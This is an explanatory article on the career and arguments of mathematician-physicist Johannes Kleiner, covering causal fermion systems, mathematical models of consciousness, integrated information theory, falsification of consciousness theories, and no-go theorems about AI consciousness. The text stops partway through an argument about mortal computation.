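# Johannes Kleiner: from mathematical physics to mathematical consciousness science

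## Who is Johannes Kleiner, and how did he move from physics to consciousness?

Johannes Kleiner is a German mathematician and physicist who works on mathematical questions in the study of consciousness. He has two doctorates. The University of Regensburg awarded him the first in 2017 for a mathematics thesis on a proposed unified theory of physics. LMU Munich awarded him the second for a thesis on consciousness, which the university published in 2025. His University of Bamberg staff page, *Dr. Dr. Johannes Kleiner*, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher.

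Kleiner comes up in the debate about AI consciousness because of two arguments in his second thesis, *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science* (2024). Each concludes that today's AI systems are not conscious if a particular assumption about consciousness is true. The first assumes that consciousness affects how a system's states change over time, and the second assumes that consciousness is a computation. The second argument is surprising because the idea that consciousness is a computation is often what makes people take conscious machines seriously. He calls both results no-go theorems, a term from physics for a proof that stated assumptions rule something out.

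### Consciousness science, and what mathematics is doing in it

Consciousness science studies how conscious experience relates to the brain and other physical systems. Conscious experience here means "what it is like" to be in some state, a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Thomas Nagel. An example is what it is like to see a clear sky, as distinct from what light does to the eye.

A theory of consciousness is a hypothesis about that relation. It is used to infer whether a system is conscious, or what it experiences, from a description of the system's physical or functional states. Integrated Information Theory (IIT), which identifies consciousness with a mathematically defined causal structure of a system, does this with equations, while most other theories do it in words. Global neuronal workspace theory, for instance, links conscious representations to a network of long-range connections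 across the brain.

Kleiner (2024), in *Mathematical Approaches in the Scientific Study of Consciousness*, puts the number of theories of consciousness in the field's own journals at 39 or more. He suspects there are so many because almost nothing constrains a new proposal, so anyone can pick a brain mechanism and conjecture that it goes with experience.

Mathematics could help researchers describe experience itself better. People can judge that orange is closer to red than to blue, and such judgements give colour experiences something like a geometry, which theorists can then try to explain. Mathematics also helps when researchers apply a theory beyond the human brain. Workspace theory requires certain "patterns of connectivity", which is precise enough for experiments on healthy people, but researchers must specify exactly which patterns count before they can apply the theory to a language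 model. Kleiner calls this work mathematical consciousness science, by analogy with mathematical physics. He doesn't take its value for granted. Most existing theories do without formalism, the field is making progress anyway, and he grants that mathematical exactness can slow down a young research programme.

### The first doctorate: causal fermion systems

Kleiner's first thesis, *Dynamics of Causal Fermion Systems* (2017), was in mathematical physics and did not concern consciousness. He wrote it under the Regensburg mathematician Felix Finster, with a scholarship from the Studienstiftung, a German foundation for gifted students. Peter Pickl of LMU Munich was the second reviewer. According to Regensburg's record, Kleiner sat the examination on 21 September 2017. The first three chapters are joint papers with Finster from 2015, 2016 and 2017.

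The theory of causal fermion systems is an attempt to derive all of fundamental physics from one mathematical object. In *Causal Fermion Systems as a Candidate for a Unified Physical Theory*, Finster and Kleiner (2015) explain it by comparison with general relativity. General relativity has objects that describe possible universes (a four-dimensional spacetime with particles and fields in it) and equations that determine which of those universes could really exist. Causal fermion systems have the same two parts, but the objects are much less familiar.

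A causal fermion system consists of three things, (H, F, ρ). H is a Hilbert space, the kind of vector space that quantum mechanics uses for its states. F is a set of operators on H, which can be thought of as matrices, each with at most n positive and n negative eigenvalues for some fixed n. ρ is a measure, a rule that assigns a volume to sets of those operators. The theory defines spacetime from these as the support of ρ, roughly the operators to which ρ gives some weight, so each point of spacetime is an operator.

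A causal fermion system can be built from ordinary physics, starting with a number of electron-like particles in flat spacetime, each with its own wave function. Each point of spacetime is assigned a matrix whose entries record how each pair of wave functions correlates there. Carrying the usual volume of spacetime over to these matrices gives a causal fermion system. In the physically interesting cases, one can recover the original points from the matrices alone.

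For the second part, the principle that selects the real universes, take two points x and y, multiply their operators, and call the eigenvalues of the product λ₁ to λ₂ₙ. The Lagrangian compares their sizes:

L(x, y) = (1/4n) Σᵢⱼ (|λᵢ| − |λⱼ|)²

If all the eigenvalues have the same absolute value, L is zero and the two points count as spacelike separated, meaning neither can influence the other. Adding up L over all pairs of points gives a number called the causal action. The physically possible systems are those whose measure ρ makes this number as small as possible under a few constraints, such as a fixed total volume.

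Nothing in this theory looks like a field that changes over time, which physicists are used to working with, and Kleiner's thesis set out to supply one. He first proved analogues of Noether's theorem, which ties each continuous symmetry of a physical theory to a conserved quantity. His versions include conservation of charge, energy and momentum as special cases. He then studied small changes to the measure ρ. A measure can be changed by reweighting it or by shifting it, and a pair made of one small change of each kind, called a "jet", behaves like a field on spacetime. He derived equations for these fields from the causal action and showed that, where a system has a suitable notion of time, the fields evolve in the way classical mechanics calls Hamiltonian.

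The field equations are approximate, and in the last chapter Kleiner proved that the corrections to them include a random term and a non-linear term. Some physicists add the same two kinds of terms to quantum mechanics to explain why a measurement has a single outcome. He wrote that this link to the foundations of quantum theory had been a main motive for the investigation.

Finster and Kleiner argue that the theory is a good candidate because quantum mechanics, general relativity and quantum field theory all follow from it as limiting cases. Any unified theory must meet this requirement, but meeting it is not experimental evidence for the theory.

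### Hanover, and the turn

After Regensburg, Kleiner became a postdoc at the Institute for Theoretical Physics of Leibniz University Hanover. The fullest public list of his posts, the Pari Center's *Johannes Kleiner*, adds that he took the Regensburg doctorate summa cum laude, but gives no dates for Hanover. It also lists visits to Oxford's Department of Computer Science, Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, and the Centre de Physique Théorique in Marseille. At least some of this visiting came before Hanover, because Kleiner already thanks all three institutions in the 2017 thesis. (He went back to Oxford later, as an academic visitor at the Mathematical Institute from September 2022 to September 2023, and the Pari Center also has him as a visiting scholar at New York University's Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness.)

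Kleiner's change of subject was public by September 2019, when he spoke at the Models of Consciousness conference in Oxford while still affiliated with the Hanover physics institute. In his talk, *On the Mathematical Basis of Models of Consciousness* (2019), he asked which mathematical structure a formal theory should use to describe experience.

Kleiner does not seem to have published an account of why he moved from physics to consciousness. In his thesis acknowledgements, he thanks Finster for the freedom to study other fields, but doesn't name them. The nearest thing to a motive is his remark to a journalist in Live Science's *Can our brains help prove the universe is conscious?* that experience is plainly part of reality, and that until we know how it relates to known physics "our understanding of the universe is incomplete". That gives a physicist a reason to care about consciousness,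 but we can only guess whether it was why Kleiner switched.

### "Mathematical Models of Consciousness"

*Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (Kleiner, 2019) accompanies the talk and appeared in *Entropy* on 30 May 2020. In it, Kleiner complains that people who build mathematical theories of consciousness argue carefully for their axioms and metaphysics but hardly at all for the mathematics. For example, a theory might represent experience as a point in some space without explaining what justifies doing so.

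The difficulty starts from what philosophers call epistemic asymmetry. Anyone with the right instruments can examine a brain state, but only the person having an experience has direct access to it. To use this in a proof, Kleiner calls an aspect of experience "non-collatable" if there is no reasonable method for establishing whether two people share it. Two people looking at the same clear sky can check that they both use the word "blue", that the same wavelength reaches their eyes, and perhaps even that similar groups of neurons are active. None of this settles whether they experience the same blue. Kleiner defines qualia, a word philosophers use in many incompatible ways, as the non-collatable aspects of experience.

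Kleiner argues that a science of qualia is still possible because people can do two things. They can recognise an experience they have had before, as when artificial strawberry flavour tastes just like the fruit, so each person can label their own experiences. They can also report relations between experiences, such as similarity, even when they can't convey the experiences. Together, the labels and relations make up what he calls an experience space, E.

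As a toy example (not Kleiner's), suppose E has three labels, A, B and C, and the only reported relation is that B resembles both A and C, which do not resemble each other. Swapping the labels A and C would leave every report true, so no report can determine which of the two a person means. B has no such ambiguity, because no reshuffling that preserves the relations can move it. Mathematicians call the set of all such reshufflings the automorphism group of E. Kleiner argues that this group measures exactly how ambiguous talk about experience is. The more irregular the structure, the fewer the reshufflings, and the more of experience ordinary science can study.

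Next he identifies the minimum a model of consciousness needs, variables and laws. The variables are experiences from E paired with physical states from some theory of the brain or of matter, and the laws select which histories of those pairs can happen. Because the labels are ambiguous, the laws must still hold after relabelling, much as the laws of general relativity must still hold after a change of coordinates. This condition leaves open how a relabelling acts on the physical states, and he argues that this freedom is useful. Researchers using the ordinary method have to group A and C together before they can theorise about them. With a formal model, they can relate each experience to physical states first and impose the symmetry afterwards, so they can at least ask why someone had experience A and not experience C.

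The framework reflects his training in physics. It separates possible configurations from the law that selects among them, as he and Finster had done when explaining causal fermion systems. He compares it to Lagrangian mechanics, which is a general way of writing down laws of nature rather than a particular law. So the framework doesn't specify which systems are conscious, and he never meant it to.

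Non-collatability is probably the step most open to attack. Some philosophers, Daniel Dennett among them, might expect a mature neuroscience to tell us whether two people's experiences match. Kleiner replies that nobody could infer or test a theory about an aspect of experience without first being able to identify that aspect across people. This seems too quick. Scientists often confirm a theory where they can check it and then trust it where they can't, and he would need to say why consciousness is an exception. The formal results don't depend on this dispute, however, since his constructions still hold if every aspect of experience is collatable.

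### The second doctorate

According to the Pari Center, Kleiner decided in 2020 to take a second PhD, at LMU Munich's Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP) and Graduate School of Systemic Neurosciences. The journal version of *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2020) already lists the MCMP as his address. His supervisor was Stephan Hartmann, who holds LMU's chair of philosophy of science and co-directs the MCMP. Ophelia Deroy and Stephan Sellmaier were the other reviewers.

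Kleiner's thesis, *Topics in mathematical consciousness science* (2025), collects ten papers on theories of consciousness, experiments, method and artificial consciousness. It does not include "Mathematical Models of Consciousness". Kleiner dated the thesis December 2024, but the defence date is blank in the deposited copy, and LMU's library record gives only the year of publication.

Kleiner was at the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy (MCMP) as a doctoral student, although he already had a doctorate. Journalists tend to describe him as a mathematician or physicist "at" the MCMP, which can overstate his position. The MCMP's *Kleiner, Johannes*, an older page, lists him as "Doctoral Fellow", and LMU Munich's *Dr. rer. nat. Johannes Kleiner* lists him as "GSN Doctoral Fellow" (GSN is the graduate school). The LMU listing looks out of date, since LMU published his finished thesis in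 2025 and the University of Bamberg gives his title as "Dr. Dr."

He has also continued to work in physics. *Causal Fermion Systems as an Effective Collapse Theory* (Finster, Kleiner and Paganini, 2024) appeared in the *Journal of Physics A* in September 2024, according to the MaRDI portal's publication list, *Johannes Kleiner*. The work goes back to the last chapter of his first thesis. The basic equation of quantum mechanics, on its own, never turns a spread-out state into a single measured result. Collapse models fix this by adding random and non-linear terms by hand. Finster, Kleiner and Paganini instead derive such terms from the causal action. They propose that an enormous number of fields pass through any laboratory and disturb the wave function. When they treat these fields as random noise, the state collapses with the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts. They conclude that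 this solves the measurement problem from first principles, but the solution depends on accepting causal fermion systems as the fundamental theory. So far it also covers only matter that moves slowly compared with light, and the relativistic version is left to future work.

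## What has he shown about theories of consciousness, and with whom?

Unlike Kleiner's general framework, IIT specifies, at least in principle, which systems are conscious, and it was an obvious theory for a mathematician to analyze. Kleiner did this with Sean Tull, a mathematician who uses category theory, a general language for describing how systems and processes fit together.

### Sean Tull: what IIT computes

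Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed integrated information theory (IIT) around an algorithm. The algorithm takes a physical system in some state and returns a description of what the system experiences and a number, Φ (phi), that measures how much it experiences.

The algorithm starts with a system made of parts, such as neurons or logic gates, and a rule giving the probabilities of its next state. Pick one group of parts. Its present state narrows down what another group was doing a moment ago and what it will do next, and IIT records this as two probability distributions. Now cut some of the connections, replace the lost signals with random noise, and measure how far the distributions move. If some cut makes no difference, the parts weren't working as a whole. So the algorithm looks for the cut that does the least damage, and the size of that damage is the level of integration:

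φ(e) = min d(e, e_z), over all cuts z

Here e is the description before cutting, e_z is the description after cut z, and d is a distance between them.

For each group, the algorithm keeps the cause and the effect with the highest integration. It combines these results into one mathematical object, then repeats the cutting on the whole system. According to IIT, the subsystem with the highest integration is the conscious one, the mathematical object computed for it is its experience, and the size of that object is Φ. If signals only run forwards through a system, some cut leaves its causes and effects unchanged, and Φ is zero.

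IIT's developers had presented all this largely through examples, which made it hard to tell the essential mathematics from the incidental. In *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020), Kleiner and Tull wrote down only what the algorithm needs. A physical system must have states, subsystems and ways of being cut. Experiences must form a space in which each one has an intensity and can be scaled up or down, and any two have a distance. An integrated information theory is then a map from systems to such spaces, built by the steps above. IIT 3.0, the version they worked from, is one example, and a quantum version by Paolo Zanardi and colleagues is another.

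This made some known faults easier to fix. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano had pointed out in 2019 that IIT 3.0 only works for systems that run in discrete time steps, whose next state depends only on the present one, and whose possible states are discrete. The voltage across a neuron's membrane, for example, varies continuously. Kleiner and Tull dealt with the two restrictions on time by fixing the state of one group of parts, letting the system run, and averaging over everything else. Continuous states are a problem because IIT relies on a probability distribution that makes all states equally likely, and no such distribution exists over an infinite range. They used a uniform measure instead, whose total need not be one. They didn't consider these replacements a satisfying general definition of IIT, but they had shown that one could change these components and keep the rest of the theory.

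The choice of distance d is a harder problem. Different distances give different values of Φ and different experiences, and IIT lacks a principled reason for choosing one. Kleiner and Tull suggest that the distance between two experiences should match how similar they are to the person having them. That seems reasonable for human colour vision, where researchers can ask people how similar two colours look, but it's hard to see how to apply it to a system that can't report its experiences.

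Tull and Kleiner later gave a similar treatment to active inference, the theory that the brain perceives and acts to minimise "free energy", roughly a measure of how badly its model of the world fits what it senses. The results in Kleiner's second thesis include a derivation of the theory's central formula and a proof that free energy is compositional, meaning roughly that you can build up the free energy of a whole model from its parts.

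### Erik Hoel: can anyone test these theories?

Better mathematics doesn't establish whether IIT is true. Kleiner and Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist then at Tufts University, took up the question of testing in a paper they posted in April 2020 and published the following year.

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, start from what an experimenter actually compares. The *prediction* is the experience someone should be having according to the theory, given data about what is going on inside them, such as a brain scan. The *inference* is the experience the experimenter concludes they are having, usually from what they say or which button they press. If the theory predicts that someone is seeing a cat and the person reports a dog, either the theory or the inference is wrong. Writing o for all the data from one trial, there is a falsification when

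inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

which means that the inferred experience isn't among those the theory allows.

Prediction and inference usually use different parts of the data. Experimenters also tend to assume, without saying so, that the internal data could change while the report stayed the same. The problem arises from this assumption, which Kleiner and Hoel call independence.

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An electronic tollbooth lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters, so its circuit steps through eight internal states, which three bits can store. They designed two such circuits. In the first, they assigned the eight bit patterns at random, and the bits depend on each other in both directions, so Φ is above zero in every state. In the second, the bits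 count in ordinary binary. The first bit flips with every coin, the second changes depending on the first, and the third depends on the first two. Nothing feeds back, so Φ is zero. Both tollbooths respond to the coins identically, but according to IIT only the first is conscious.

Kleiner and Hoel's substitution argument generalises this:

1. Take any trial, with its report and the theory's prediction.
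2. Unless the theory is empty, it makes an incompatible prediction for some other internal data.
3. By independence, there is a possible system that has this other internal data and still gives the original report.
4. The experimenter infers the same experience in both systems, because the reports are the same. The two predictions have nothing in common, so if the inference is right, at least one prediction is wrong.

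The steps work for every possible report, so either every inference from reports is mistaken or the theory is false before anyone runs the experiment.

In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues published an earlier version of this worry, the "unfolding argument", which applied only to IIT. It relies on converting a neural network with feedback into a forward-only network with the same outputs. Kleiner and Hoel think it is a mistake to blame IIT. Their theorem covers any theory that makes predictions from internal data, if that data is independent of reports. The substitute system could be a differently built neural network or a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer).

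Defining consciousness by what a system can report does not solve the problem. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if the report data fixes the prediction data, which they call strict dependence, a theory is either already falsified or impossible to test. This is because the experimenter can work out from the design of the experiment whether prediction and report could ever disagree, so running it adds nothing. Strict dependence holds for behaviourist theories, on which to be conscious just is to behave in certain ways, and Kleiner and Hoel also put some versions of global workspace theory in this group.

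They offer two ways out of the dilemma. One is "lenient dependency", where reports constrain the internal data without fully determining it. They knew of no existing theory or method of testing that achieves this. The other is to give up the assumption that physics is causally closed, so that an experience could affect the brain in ways the physical facts alone would not predict.

Researchers could also trust reports only from humans. Kleiner and Hoel reply that this treats the behaviour of every other creature as no evidence, even that of an animal that seems to be in pain. But a scientist could instead give a report more or less weight depending on what kind of system produced it. Nobody infers, for example, that a tollbooth is conscious because it lifts a barrier. The inference would then depend partly on what is inside the system, which might be a form of lenient dependency. Their second,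 more serious reply is that even within one human brain, the internal data can probably vary while the report stays fixed, particularly when experimenters stimulate the brain magnetically. How much the data can vary is an empirical question.

Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, disputes step 3, arguing that changing a system's insides doesn't always change the prediction. Suppose a theory's predictions depend only on abstract functional states, defined by how they lead to one another and to outputs, and not on how the hardware encodes them. The two tollbooths then have the same states, so the theory makes the same prediction for both. Ganesh proves that no substitution can falsify a theory of this kind.

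Hoel (2026), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, replies that an objection along these lines leads to the other half of the dilemma: if predictions change only when behaviour does, they can never conflict with it. Ganesh had tried to avoid this by noting, correctly, that a single output doesn't reveal which functional state a system is in. But his proof holds fixed all of a system's inputs and outputs, and those together do seem to settle the prediction. So Hoel has the stronger argument if the experimenter's evidence is a system's complete behaviour, but any real experiment collects only a handful of reports, and the predictions of Ganesh's theory could still conflict with those.

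### Hoel's argument about language models

In his paper, first posted in December 2025, Hoel mainly argues that current large language models aren't conscious, using what he calls the "Kleiner-Hoel dilemma".

Hoel compares a language model with a gigantic table that lists the output the model would give to every possible input. The table has almost no inner workings, so a theory could only count it as conscious because of its outputs. The experimenter relies on those outputs too, which makes the theory untestable. Between the table and the language model, Hoel places a neural network with a single hidden layer, which can approximate the model's responses to any desired accuracy if it is wide enough. If a theory counts the language model as conscious because of something the table lacks, such as many layers, replacing the model with the table changes the theory's prediction but not the outputs,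 so the substitution argument applies. Any theory that counts the language model as conscious is therefore either untestable or already false.

To conclude from this that language models are not conscious, Hoel openly assumes that some testable and informative theory of consciousness is true. Without that assumption, he has shown only that there could be no scientific theory on which they are conscious. This is a much weaker claim, because language models could be conscious even if nobody could ever test it.

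The argument could also imply that humans aren't conscious. Hoel answers that humans learn continually, and if every experience changes the brain, a fixed table can't replace it. A deployed language model's weights stay fixed, and it keeps track of a conversation only because it receives the whole transcript as input at every turn. Hoel treats continual learning as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, and leaves open whether models might be conscious during training.

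Hoel's argument that a theory based on learning isn't trivial looks weak. He describes two systems that behave identically but differ in their internal capacity to change, so the theory makes different predictions about them. But this is the same pattern that was supposed to falsify the other theories. He does say that experiments should test learning itself, which would eventually expose a fixed substitute, but he grants that he hasn't ruled out substitutes that learn.

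Hoel thanks Kleiner for conversations and feedback, but Kleiner isn't an author, and the argument about language models is Hoel's own. Hoel doesn't seem to think the question of whether AI is conscious is settled. In November 2026, he wrote in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) that a world in which AI had been proven non-conscious was "clearly not our world today". He proposes designing AI systems so that theories of consciousness have as little as possible to apply to, with the lookup table as one model to aim for.

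### Tim Ludwig: when does experience have a structure?

In 2019, Kleiner complained that theorists rarely justify the mathematical spaces they use to represent experience. He returned to this problem with Tim Ludwig, a physicist at Utrecht University who also co-wrote one of the no-go theorems about AI with him. Their paper came out as a preprint in January 2023 and later in the philosophy journal *Synthese*.

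In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) first show that the usual standard for attributing a mathematical structure to experience is too weak. Theorists typically check that the points of a space correspond to aspects of experience, such as colours, and that the space obeys the right axioms. For example, a topology describes how points are connected without measuring distances. Any set of colours has a topology that separates every colour from all the others, and another that groups the colours into two blocks. Both obey the axioms, but they contradict each other, and a theorist can define either without consulting experience.

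Kleiner and Ludwig also require that every relation in the structure correspond to something in the experience that changes if and only if a change of experience fails to preserve that relation.

Their example is similarity between colours. Someone looks at an orange reference chip, a blue chip and a red chip, and experiences blue as less similar to orange than red is. This gives an ordering of the colours. If the blue and red chips swap places, the ordering no longer holds between the two positions, and the experience of "less similar" between them disappears too. If green replaces blue and yellow replaces red, both the ordering and the experience remain (for most people, presumably). Since the two are always preserved or lost together, the ordering is a structure of the experience and more than a convenient description.

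The example is almost too easy, because Kleiner and Ludwig define the ordering by the experience it has to match. The definition matters more for what it excludes, such as the metric spaces many theorists use, in which the distance between two experiences is a real number. Mathematicians construct the real numbers from things like infinite sequences of fractions, and Kleiner and Ludwig see nothing in experience that corresponds to those. They conclude that a metric space, strictly understood, can only be an auxiliary tool. That seems to apply to Kleiner's own work with Tull, which also uses real numbers for distances between experiences.

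Kleiner calls the definition perhaps the most important contribution of his second thesis to the field. Researchers can use it to check a proposal about the structure of experience, though it doesn't specify what that structure is. Some of the checking is empirical. For instance, only experiments can settle whether "less similar than" is always transitive in people's experience.

### The criticism of closure

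In the same thesis, Kleiner traces the problem of testing back to what he calls the closure paradigm. Researchers take neuroscience's account of the brain as given and add a theory about which parts of it go with experience. They don't allow the account itself to change to make room for consciousness. So consciousness has no part of its own in how the brain works, and neuroscience could in principle explain why someone says "that hurts" without mentioning pain. (Anyone who thinks that pain simply *is* a brain process will object that the explanation does include the pain, under another name.)

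Kleiner proposes instead to let theories of consciousness revise the neuroscience. If experience makes a difference to what the brain does, a theory can predict that difference, and experimenters can look for it in the brain without relying on reports. Kleiner and Hoel had already listed this as a possible solution, but they gave no example of a brain process that might show such a difference.

They also used temperature to explain why other sciences don't face the same problem. A physicist can measure the energy of a gas's molecules and separately read its temperature off a thermometer, whereas in consciousness science the physical state of the brain determines both the scan and the report. Ganesh objects that the thermometer reading depends on the molecules too. This seems right, and suggests that closure may not be the source of the problem. A working thermometer can't keep showing the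 same temperature while the average energy of the molecules around it changes, but a system can keep giving the same reports while its internal state changes a great deal. If that is the real difference, a theory could become testable without giving up closure, provided someone found a similarly tight link between reports and the system's internal state.

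## What does he argue about AI consciousness?

If experience affects what a brain does, as Kleiner suggested when he criticised closure, it should presumably affect what a conscious machine does too. Kleiner and Tim Ludwig argue that experience cannot affect what a computer chip does, because engineers make sure that the chip carries out only its specified computation.

Kleiner and Ludwig posted the argument in April 2023 as *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*. The journal *Neuroscience of Consciousness* accepted a revised version, *The case for neurons*, in October 2024. In it, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) kept the theorem and its proof almost unchanged but rewrote their case for its main assumption.

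### Dynamical relevance

They call this assumption dynamical relevance. Roughly, consciousness is dynamically relevant if a system's states change over time differently because the system is conscious.

The exact definition compares two theories. M is a theory of consciousness. T is a "reference theory", such as a piece of neuroscience or physics, which describes the same system without mentioning consciousness. Each predicts how the system will evolve from a given starting state. Write k_M for M's prediction, k_T for T's prediction, and k_M|T for the part of M's prediction that T has terms for, which leaves out the experiences. Consciousness is dynamically relevant according to M, with respect to T, if

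S is conscious in k_M ⇒ k_M|T ≠ k_T

for every system S and every starting state. In other words, whenever a system is conscious, T alone gets its behaviour at least slightly wrong. For consciousness to be dynamically relevant in fact, the *true* theory of consciousness has to meet this condition for some reference theory.

Kleiner and Ludwig illustrate dynamical relevance with a capacitor discharging through a resistor. In the simplest model, the voltage falls as V(t) = V₀e^(−t/RC), where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. Heating the resistor changes R, so the voltage falls at a different rate. Temperature is therefore dynamically relevant with respect to the simple model, unlike the colour of the resistor's coating.

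### Why a chip leaves no room

Chip makers check their processors in two stages. Before manufacture, engineers use simulations and formal methods to check that the design, given the physics of semiconductors, will carry out the specified computation. Electrons can tunnel through a thin oxide layer in a transistor, for instance, and the designers have to stop this leakage from changing any results. After manufacture, they test that the physical chip also behaves as specified. The argument then goes:

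1. Verification rules out or suppresses anything that would change a processor's computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, something does change the system's computation.
3. AI systems run on verified processors.
4. So if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems aren't conscious.

Suppose, to use an example that isn't theirs, that a processor has to add 2 and 3. In binary that is 010 plus 011, and the specified result is 101. If consciousness flipped the last bit, the processor would return 100. The engineers would treat this as a bug and fix the design or throw the chip away. The chips they sell return 101 whether or not anything is conscious. A language model's answer comes from a huge number of such operations, each using the results of earlier ones, so consciousness has no opportunity to change it.

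But consciousness might affect a chip without changing any bits. A chip counts a range of voltages as a 1, so consciousness could change a voltage slightly and leave the answer at 101. Most of the formal proof deals with this possibility. It relies on the premise that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. A second chip could perform the same computation while evolving exactly as physics alone predicts. By the premise, if the first chip is conscious, so is the second. But under dynamical relevance, a conscious system can't evolve exactly as physics alone predicts, so the second chip isn't conscious, and therefore neither is the first.

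This premise is stronger than Kleiner and Ludwig make it sound. They take it from a definition on which an AI system is conscious only if it is conscious in at least one run of its computation, which they call "a very weak condition". That definition seems compatible with consciousness also depending on the voltages. Anyone who thinks consciousness acts below the level of bits has an obvious reason to think the voltages matter. The simpler case, where consciousness would have to change the bits themselves, doesn't need the premise.

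### Is consciousness dynamically relevant?

The theorem is conditional, and Kleiner and Ludwig say explicitly that they haven't established its main assumption. They see the purpose of a no-go theorem as directing research towards its assumptions.

They find dynamical relevance plausible mainly because of how experiments on consciousness work. A researcher might flash an image at someone, follow it with a mask, and ask her to press a button if she consciously saw the image. Her button presses are evidence about her experience only if they depend on it. The same is true of brain recordings and of what people say about consciousness. So if consciousness made no difference to anything physical, consciousness science might not make sense.

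Kleiner and Ludwig have changed their minds about how strong the case for dynamical relevance is. In April 2023, they judged that scientific practice "largely speaks in favour" of it. In a second version, posted that November, they called the argument "a very good, if not compelling, reason" to accept it (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023). In the journal version, they say only that dynamical relevance "could well be" a necessary condition for studying consciousness empirically.

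They also changed their minds about which theories satisfy the assumption. In April 2023, Kleiner and Ludwig sorted them like this:

- Interactive dualism, on which a non-physical mind acts on the brain, satisfies it. So does strong emergence, on which consciousness has fundamental causal powers that its parts lack.
- Type identity theory, on which experiences simply are brain states, doesn't. Nor do Russellian panpsychism, David Chalmers's form of dualism, weak emergence or IIT.
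- Most versions of functionalism, which identifies mental states by the roles they play, leave the question open. So do global workspace theory and higher-order thought theory.

In the journal version, some forms of weak emergence arguably satisfy the assumption, and so does global workspace theory, because a brain with a workspace processes information differently from one without. The verdict on IIT is now mixed. Its algorithm doesn't change a system's physical evolution, so consciousness makes no difference to it, but Kleiner and Ludwig think this conflicts with IIT's metaphysics, which puts experience first, and that the mathematics may need revising.

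### The functionalist objection

The new verdict on workspace theory is hard to reconcile with the proof. Kleiner and Ludwig prove a lemma that if consciousness is dynamically relevant with respect to neuroscience, it is also relevant with respect to the most fundamental reference theory. They say that for practical purposes this can be quantum theory. Together, the verdict and the lemma imply that quantum theory, with nothing added, makes wrong predictions about every conscious brain. Some people believe this, but it isn't an obvious part of workspace theory, and a workspace made of ordinary neurons doesn't seem to need it.

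The problem appears with temperature, which makes a difference with respect to the simple circuit model but not with respect to a full physics of the resistor's atoms, because that physics already includes their thermal motion. So temperature's relevance in the circuit model doesn't carry over to atomic physics. The lemma excludes such cases by assuming that all the reference theories agree with one another, which the simple circuit model and atomic physics do not. If consciousness is to the brain roughly what temperature is to the resistor, someone can press a button because of what she experienced without violating physics, and the theorem doesn't apply.

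A functionalist can say the same about chips. A chess program affects which move appears on the screen without any transistor breaking its specification. If consciousness is something a program does, it could affect an AI system's behaviour in the same way. In an online discussion of AI consciousness, Diacoumis makes the general point that, for a functionalist, consciousness isn't an "additional ingredient" that could be missing while everything else stayed the same.

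Kleiner and Ludwig don't list this objection, but two of their replies bear on it. One is that a chip's design forces it to follow a formal system that is "independent of consciousness". Functionalists would agree that the instruction set is independent of consciousness, but not that the running program is. The other is that "making a difference" is too loose a description of dynamical relevance. Consciousness has to change how the system evolves compared with the reference theory, and an enabling condition or a grounding relation isn't enough. That is a fair clarification, but it weakens the argument from experiments, which showed only that button presses must depend on experience in *some* way.

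The same issue affects a conclusion they call "slightly funny", that if an AI system says it is conscious, this can't be *because* it is conscious. If consciousness caused the statement, it would be dynamically relevant, and then by the theorem the system wouldn't be conscious. But this argument only works if a cause has to change what physics or the chip's specification would otherwise predict, and the chess program is a cause without doing that.

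### Faulty chips and other hardware

Kleiner and Ludwig address the objection that verification is imperfect, so consciousness could act through the errors engineers miss. They answer that those errors are mostly random, while the effects of consciousness should be systematic. This seems right, because a fault that turns up occasionally in an unpredictable place couldn't support anything as regular as the link between being in pain and saying so.

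Some people object that the theorem would implausibly rule out consciousness in every deterministic system. Kleiner and Ludwig reply that determinism isn't the problem. A deterministic brain could follow laws in which consciousness plays a part, whereas engineers make a chip follow rules they wrote without reference to consciousness.

The theorem covers CPUs, GPUs, TPUs and any other processor that engineers verify in this way. Chips that compute with probabilities are less clear. Engineers would check that the results follow the specified probabilities, so consciousness could still influence individual results as long as the overall frequencies came out right. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that this is enough freedom. (Language models already pick words partly at random, but they normally get their random numbers from an ordinary deterministic program.)

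They are also unsure about quantum computers. Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have explored the idea that consciousness collapses the wave function during measurement. If something like this is true, verification might not rule out consciousness in a quantum computer. But a quantum computer is probably no more capable of consciousness than an ordinary one if consciousness has nothing to do with measurement.

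The theorem doesn't apply to living tissue, because nobody verifies a brain. A reviewer had worried that it might, because on some views particular physical states are enough for consciousness. Seth discusses one such view, biological naturalism, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. It holds that only living things are conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig answer that someone can hold this view whether or not they accept dynamical relevance, since the view is about which physical states go with experience and dynamical relevance is about how the two change together over time.

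### Consciousness as mortal computation

Functionalists can reject dynamical relevance, but Kleiner's other argument assumes their view. Computational functionalism, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, is the view that consciousness is a computation. Kleiner (2024) argues in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* that if this view is true, consciousness can't be the kind of computation that today's computers perform.

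Ordinary software is separate from hardware. Anyone can copy a program, or a neural network's weights, to another machine, so nothing is lost when the first machine breaks. In 2022 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described an alternative he called mortal computation, in which a system could learn to exploit the peculiarities of one piece of hardware, such as irregular connections that nobody has mapped. What it learned would be useless anywhere else, so the computation "dies with the hardware".

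Nobody has a positive definition of mortal computation yet, so Kleiner defines it by what it isn't. Every processor has an instruction set, a fixed list of operations it can perform, and a program strings these together. He calls a computation immortal if it consists of such reference operations in some combination, and mortal if it doesn't. His argument is short:

1. If computational functionalism is true, there is some computation, c*, that every system capable of feeling pain can perform. (The same holds for other experiences, perhaps with different computations.)
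2. Some animal can feel pain but can't run the instruction set of any existing programming language.
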